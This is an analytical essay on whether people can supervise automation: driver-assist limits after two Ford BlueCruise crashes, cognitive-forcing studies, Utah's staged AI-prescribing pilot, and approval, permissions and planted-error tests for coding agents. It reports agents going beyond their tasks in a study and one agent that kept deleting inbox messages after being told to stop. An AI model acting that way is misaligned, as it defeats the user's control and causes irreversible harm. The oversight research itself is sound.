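Ford's BlueCruise, the system in the two fatal crashes of 2024, has one limit that works well, called geofencing. Its hands-free mode runs only on motorways for which the car has detailed maps, and only where the lanes are wide enough and the bends gentle enough. Drivers can't ignore this limit as they can a line in the manual about unsuitable roads. The NTSB, which in 2017 asked six other carmakers for something similar, praised Ford's geofencing.

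The other limits are looser. Hands-free mode stops at 80 mph, but a driver who accelerates past that switches to hands-on mode, which works at up to 113 mph on most roads with clear lane markings. Drivers can leave off the feature that matches the car's speed to limits read from signs and maps, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. They can also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Hands-free driving continues through roadworks with a lower speed limit unless lanes close or become too narrow.

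The Philadelphia driver was doing about 27 mph over the limit in roadworks, which is more than the speed feature allows even at its largest margin. The car's recorders don't store whether the feature was on, but the NTSB inferred from her speed that it was off. The NTSB accepts that Ford's approach leaves drivers responsible for their own speed, but objects that drivers would have to weigh the risk of speeding against sensor weaknesses that few of them understand.

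In its April letters, the NTSB asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set speed margins that suit the traffic, the road and the system's abilities. It also asked the transport department for guidelines on maximum speeds and on designs that keep drivers engaged. The department's existing policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5.

These requests have gaps. They cover only new Fords, and guidelines would not bind anyone. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers leave the speed feature off, but in its letter it asked only for better margins when the feature is on. Ford could comply with the literal wording, and another driver could still go 72 mph in a 45 mph zone with the feature off.

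### How much time does a lower speed buy?

On the Philadelphia bend, a driver could see the stopped car from about 524 feet away. If *D* is that distance, *v* the speed and *a* the braking deceleration, the driver must start braking within

*t* = *D*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

to stop in time. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road (22.5 feet per second, per second).

| Speed | Why this speed | Time left to start braking |
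|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | Limit in the roadworks | 6.5 s |
| 65 mph | Limit plus Ford's largest margin | 3.4 s |
| 71 mph | Roughly the speed in the crash | 2.7 s |
| 80 mph | Hands-free ceiling | 1.9 s |
| 113 mph | Hands-on ceiling | None; the car can't stop in 524 feet |

Forcing the speed feature on at its most generous setting would have given the driver 0.7 more seconds, compared with nearly four if the car had been held to the speed limit.

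Speed also determines how long a driver can safely look away. BlueCruise lets drivers look away for five seconds before it alerts them. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, people who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds then took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. A driver who looks away for the full five seconds may therefore take seven seconds to respond, which on this bend is safe only below about 43 mph. A three-second limit, like Euro NCAP's, would raise the safe speed to about 53 mph. This is the worst case, where the hazard comes into view just as the driver looks away, and a driver can sometimes swerve instead of braking. Even so, the limit should be shorter at 80 mph than at 40.

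A speed cap would have done much less in San Antonio, where the driver had more than nine seconds to start braking and didn't.

### Safeguards and lockouts

A safeguard that the driver can't switch off helps most when it fails at different times from the driver. If a driver misses 10% of hazards and emergency braking independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. But a stationary car at night is hard for both to recognise. Emergency braking was already on in both Fords, so the NTSB's request would have changed nothing in these two crashes, but it would be easy to carry out and is still worth granting. A driver may have a good reason to turn off emergency braking while driving manually, but it's hard to think of one while software steers.

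Lockouts change drivers' incentives. One person triggered most of the lockouts in the month-long Tesla study, which suggests that they mainly affect the few drivers who ignore every other warning. The San Antonio driver would probably never have triggered one, because he looked up briefly whenever the car alerted him.

A system's final response to a driver who ignores every alert also needs care. BlueCruise's can leave the car almost stationary in a motorway lane, the kind of hazard both Fords hit. Braking may still be the least bad option if the driver has passed out. If the driver eventually responds, the car could hand back control and keep the automation off for the next few trips.

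### Sharing the steering

*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* notes that alerts and lockouts respond after attention has lapsed, and attributes part of the problem to how drivers take over. In many cars, steering against the system switches it off, so at any moment either the car or the driver is steering. This gives drivers the impression that the automation can replace them.

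Shared or "cooperative" steering lets the driver and the car steer at once. The motor yields to a lighter push on the wheel and stays on while the driver adjusts the car's position. The car then keeps less exactly to the middle of the lane, and drivers can feel this, which discourages them from leaving the steering to the car. The NTSB reports that Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura found in 2024 that such systems improve drivers' engagement. Shared steering is an appealing answer to Bainbridge's problem because the driver keeps practising and gets constant small reminders that the system is imperfect.

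The idea deserves stronger evidence than it has. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura work for JTEKT, which makes steering systems, as their earlier paper *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS* shows, so independent tests would be welcome. Nissan owners were more cautious in the 2021 survey, but this is only weak support because the brands differ in too many other ways.

Cooperative steering also does nothing for a driver whose hands are off the wheel, so a maker that offers hands-free driving gives up most of the benefit. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) lists Ford alongside Nissan as a maker that used cooperative steering at the time of the study. Yet the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it.

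### Deciding before seeing the advice

Clinicians and office workers have no physical controls to hold, as drivers do, so designers have tried to keep them thinking about the system's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

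| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on these questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

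The forcing groups found the right ingredient on 57% of all questions, and the comparison groups on 56%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. A rough calculation from these averages puts accuracy when the AI was right at about 72% in the comparison groups and 67% in the forcing groups, which suggests that forcing replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

Average ratings were close, at 3.62 out of 5 for forcing designs and 3.78 for immediate advice. The difference was not significant, although people are often said to dislike forcing designs. But people tended to handle wrong advice better with the systems they liked less, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

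Newer tests of cognitive forcing are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people were prompted to examine the assumptions behind the plan, and others to consider what would happen if a step changed. The first group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the second, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. The abstract's claim that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias people picked up from AI advice, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing made automation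 bias worse.

Limiting what the AI shows may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged features of the case, people's decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without it.

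*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When the AI was unsure about a question, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points if the AI was right, but didn't significantly raise it if the AI was wrong. Having people answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers avoided this imbalance.

### What can Utah's three stages detect?

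Staged release starts with a person checking everything and loosens the checks as evidence builds up. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments without patients having to see a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

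The table shows what a clean record at each point would prove, with one prescription per patient and an invented weekly sample of 20.

| Reviews with no error found | Error rate ruled out (95% confidence) | If reviewers notice only half of errors | Chance of a clean record if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3% | 6% | 37% |
| All 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| One week's sample of 20 | 14% | 28% | 82% |

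The first stage can catch software that is plainly bad, but a system that makes one mistake in 100 has a better than one in three chance of getting through without a mistake. The second stage is much more informative, but the physician finds errors after the patient has the prescription. The weekly sample of 20 is weak, because if an update raised the error rate to 1%, the first mistake would take about five and a half weeks on average to appear in it.

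The third column matters because reviewing physicians can also over-rely on the software. After approving 90 sensible prescriptions, a doctor may give the 91st very little thought. Utah could measure this by having physicians prescribe for some patients before seeing the software's choice, and by planting a few wrong prescriptions among those awaiting approval. Setting a pass mark for each stage would also help, since reaching the 500th patient doesn't by itself show that the software is ready for less supervision.

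For acne creams, these stages seem reasonable. The usual harm is irritated skin, which the patient will notice and can generally reverse by stopping the cream. An error rate just under 0.6% would be alarming for blood thinners. Much of the safety therefore comes from the short list of treatments the software may choose from, and Utah should not assume that 500 error-free acne prescriptions justify the same schedule for another drug. The state added two other pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

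### Should makers skip shared supervision?

Some engineers would refuse partial automation. They argue that if people can't supervise a good system for hours, makers should keep the driver driving, with emergency braking in the background, until the car needs no driver. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, took this route after lending employees a motorway-driving system in 2013. The employees knew they were supposed to watch the road, but John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones.

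Waymo's results have since strengthened the argument. The company reported that in 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, its taxis had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is Waymo's own comparison, but the gap is large. It is less informative about deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, only one or two would be expected over that distance. Skipping partial automation also seems to sacrifice little, since IIHS found scant evidence that it prevents crashes.

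However, Waymo compared its taxis with human drivers, so its figures can't show that a driverless car is safer than a well-supervised one. Waymo also chooses the cities its cars work in and maintains the cars itself. A carmaker can't yet offer a driverless car to someone in rural Finland. Driverless cars still need supervision during development, as the death of Elaine Herzberg showed. Paid test drivers do that job instead of customers, and the company can train, rotate and watch them. This is an improvement, but the Uber car that killed Herzberg had a paid test driver behind the wheel.

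Level 3 is a compromise, but it works only if the car detects its limits early enough for the driver to take over. Some carmakers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand.

I would be wary of a complete ban on partial automation, because the evidence against it comes mostly from

 systems that let drivers disengage easily. A version with shared steering, strict speed limits and a short permitted look away might do better, and nobody has tested that combination against crashes.

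### When limits cost more than they save

The opposite objection is that limits drive people away from systems that would have helped them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance and is studied less. It cites work in which people hesitated to accept predictions from models far more accurate than they were. Carmakers add that if one of them caps its cars' speed and a rival doesn't, some buyers will choose the rival, and the roads will be no safer.

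How much disuse would cancel out a limit? Let *m* be the crash rate in manual driving, *r*₀ the rate with the unrestricted system and *r*₁ the rate with the limit. If drivers use the unrestricted system for a share *u*₀ of their miles and the limited one for a share *u*₁, the limit prevents crashes overall when

*u*₁(*m* − *r*₁) > *u*₀(*m* − *r*₀).

Suppose manual driving causes ten crashes over some distance, the unrestricted system nine and the limited one seven. The limit is worth having unless it cuts use by more than two-thirds. With a much better system that causes five crashes unrestricted and four limited, the limit increases total crashes if it cuts use by more than a sixth. If the unrestricted system is worse than manual driving, crashes fall when people stop using it and drive manually.

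The objection is therefore strongest for systems that are already much safer than people, and a maker that raises it should have to show both that its system is that safe and that drivers would stop using it under the stricter setting. The maker could test the second claim by randomly giving some cars that setting. The commercial point is a good argument for applying the same limits to every maker.

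### The time-available rule

These cases suggest a rule. An authority should limit a system's autonomy where the person can't detect and correct its failure in the time available, unless the system is safe enough without the person. In symbols, the operator counts as a safeguard only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(available).

The times on the left should come from tests of ordinary users who have had months to get used to the system. In the San Antonio crash, an attentive driver would have had ample time to avoid the Honda, so a calculation based on attentive drivers would have passed the system.

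To correct an error, a person needs to be able to recognise it as well as have enough time. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were under no time pressure, and more time might not have helped them. They needed independent evidence, such as their own reading made before they saw the suggestion.

When a system fails the test, its maker can lower its speed, narrow its conditions of use, have it warn people earlier, or make its actions easier to undo. The maker can also stop relying on the person and show that the system is safe alone. This last option keeps the rule from banning useful automation. For example, a weapon used during a mass missile attack would be judged by how often it errs on its own.

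The rule is harder to apply where nobody knows how long a proper check takes. Lumbroso gives the example of coding agents that ask a person to approve a command whose consequences the person cannot realistically assess in the time available. Under the rule, that approval does not count, and the agent should have only the permissions it could safely have with nobody watching.

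## How should reliance on software agents be assessed?

An AI agent is software that plans a task and carries it out over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. If someone asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a program, it reads the files, changes some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Its user can supervise it in three ways:

- approve actions one at a time, as the agent requests them;
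- set permissions in advance, so that the agent may, for example, read any file in a folder but must ask before deleting one;
- let the agent finish, then review the result.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar range, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes. It also states that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. Most published data on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

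### From approving to watching

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the largest set of figures. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

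Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch as many mistakes as new users. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. An agent that no longer stops for approval also does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt.

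It is also possible that few users changed their habits. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always let the agent run freely and 800 never do. If 60% of the first group and 22.5% of the second are still using it 750 sessions later, 120 of the remaining 300 users let it run freely. The share rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody changed their habits. Anthropic could check this by following the same accounts over time.

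In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What does a 97% approval rate show?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click through by reflex, a problem it calls approval fatigue. It may well be right, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, because over-reliance depends on how many of the requests should have been refused.

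Suppose users refuse 30 requests out of 1,000:

| Requests that deserved refusal | Most that users can have caught | Possible over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% to 100% |
| 30 | 30 | 0% to 100% |
| 100 | 30 | 70% to 100% |

If a supervisor approves 97% of requests and a share *b* of all requests deserved refusal, the over-reliance rate must be at least 1 − 0.03/*b*. This bound is above zero only if *b* is above 3%. For a good agent doing routine work, *b* is probably far lower, and a perfect supervisor would then approve more than 97% of requests.

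Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse some requests. But plans are easier to read than computer commands, people can disagree with them as a matter of taste, and they may deserve refusal more often.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a test that does measure over-reliance, using a planted error. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.)

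Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although the drop may also occur because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner.

The test was well designed, with many participants who each faced one rare fault. They were working on projects that weren't their own and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users, although knowing about the evaluation may have offset this. Anthropic doesn't report how often participants refused harmless commands, so readers can't assess under-reliance from this experiment.

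Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most approvals with "auto mode", in which a second automated check decides whether each action may go ahead. That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers refused 137 of the commands it blocked (15%) but only six of the 116 it missed (5%), so having a person approve every action as well would have raised the total to just 89.6%.

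Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, so someone independent should repeat the experiment. Still, the true catch rate could be much higher than the reported 13.6% without making human approval look like a strong safeguard.

### Fewer requests, or better ones?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a tool can become less safe by asking its user more often, since each request uses up attention the user may need to catch a dangerous one. As a rough illustration based on the tester figures, suppose a user catches 17% of dangerous requests when a tool asks only about a small number of the riskiest actions, but 5% when it asks about everything. The user then catches more dangerous actions overall with the selective tool if it asks about more than 5/17, or about 30%, of them.

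Asking users for permission less often is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were needed for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

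People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven unneeded actions and refused 5.9% of the needed ones, nearly the same rates as the invented Operator B. Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet around 60% of the unneeded actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved most of the agent's requests.

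Fatigue can't easily explain this, because the group with fewer requests approved more of them. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already protected themselves, but the study can't show that. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so the comparison was not fully random. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. The most popular unneeded action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the first group's over-reliance rate falls to 32%.

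An approval request can also fail to show the user what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show the action's effects. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever code is inside the script, which reading the command more carefully wouldn't reveal.

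People who supervise an agent carefully in one way may be careless in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The finished code may look fine even if the agent exposed a password while writing it.

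Some people skip the final review too. Amplifying counted 268 changes by coding agents that significant software projects accepted in summer 2026, and 54.5% had no human listed as a reviewer. The sample is small, and whoever instructed the agent may have read the code without being listed.

### What carries over from cars and aircraft?

Planted errors are easier to use here than in a car, because a software company can display a dangerous command that will never run. An employer could do the same during ordinary work, as airports do with images of weapons. The test should match the way people supervise:

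| How the user supervises | What to plant | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves single actions | A request for a harmful or unneeded action | The user approves it |
| Sets permissions in advance | A task in which a broad rule would allow harm | The rule lets the action through |
| Watches and interrupts | A visible wrong turn in a simulated run | The user steps in too late or not at all |
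| Reviews the result | A fault in the finished work | The user accepts the work |

Anthropic's published test covers only the first row, and auto mode has since made that row less important. Each test also needs actions and results that look odd but are correct, to measure under-reliance.

Logs are better for agents than for cars, because the software can record every request, how the user answered and how long they took. They still don't show which approved requests were dangerous.

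Operating limits need more adaptation. Ford can map the motorways where its hands-free system works, but an agent's maker can't anticipate every task a user might type in, so it can instead limit what the agent can affect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. Users seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

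Staged permissions can follow the same principle. IMDA describes how the company Dayos divides its support tickets. Its agent handles the 60% that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Reversibility matters most when the user supervises an agent by interrupting it. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She had noticed the error, which is usually the hard part. A driver who notices a mistake can normally brake, but an agent's user may have no equivalent way to stop it.

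### What doesn't carry over?

An examiner can list the hazards that a motorway driver must notice. The hazards for a user of a software agent are harder to list, because the same agent may write software and plan holidays. A user who catches a dangerous command may miss a false figure in a report, and many tasks have no agreed right answer. A certificate would therefore have to name the kinds of task and error it covered.

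Agents also change too fast for approval to last long. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of auto mode in March. Auto mode became the default for many new Claude Code sessions in August, and in October Anthropic said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. A user who passed a test of approving commands in July could have been supervising in a very different way by the end of August. But a company could easily retest after every major update, because 1,000 testers are enough to measure a catch rate of about 14% to within roughly two percentage points.

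The hardest difference from aviation is that many users can't judge an agent's work. An airline pilot can fly the aircraft without the autopilot, but people use agents for things they can't do themselves. Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't need to read. He could try each function and look at screenshots, and he noticed when text was too small. But he couldn't verify the reasons for the technical choices, and a security flaw might never have shown up on the screen.

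Asking the agent to explain itself may not prevent over-reliance. Lumbroso cites research in which explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency. For users who lack the expertise to judge an answer, an assessment should therefore test whether they know when to get help, such as from a specialist or an independent check.

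### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, is the most detailed on this subject. It tells organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, payments and unusual behaviour. Approval requests should be short and clear, and reviewers should have the expertise to judge them. The first version, in January 2026, recommended regular audits of whether oversight works but didn't explain how to do them. The May update suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

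These are useful warning signs, and IMDA says only that a low override rate "may" signal rubber-stamping. But the override rate has the same problem as the 97% approval rate. A manager who treated it as a target could raise it by getting staff to refuse more good actions. Planted errors would fix this, and IMDA could add them to its list of audit methods. IMDA's guidance is also voluntary, and the tests it recommends before deployment measure the agent's performance, not the user's.

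In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that focuses on security and on helping agents work together. Monitaur's *The Autonomy Paradox*, a vendor's blog post, refers companies to NIST AI 800-4, which covers monitoring AI systems after deployment. Neither the initiative nor NIST AI 800-4 requires makers to measure how often users miss an agent's errors.

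The EU has no separate oversight rule for agents. Article 14 of the AI Act will cover an agent used for a high-risk purpose such as hiring, but generally not one that writes ordinary software or books flights. Data-protection authorities have been more active, though their concern is mainly personal data. The French authority, CNIL, has published a note on agents, and its British and Spanish counterparts have also issued material, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

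No authority appears to test users' reliance on a general-purpose agent before its release. Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the evidence so far mostly supports that argument. Anthropic would rather governments focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. A regulator that took this advice would still need to measure whether they can. It could start by asking developers for the results of tests that plant errors among an agent's actions and record how often ordinary users catch them, and how often they refuse actions that were fine.
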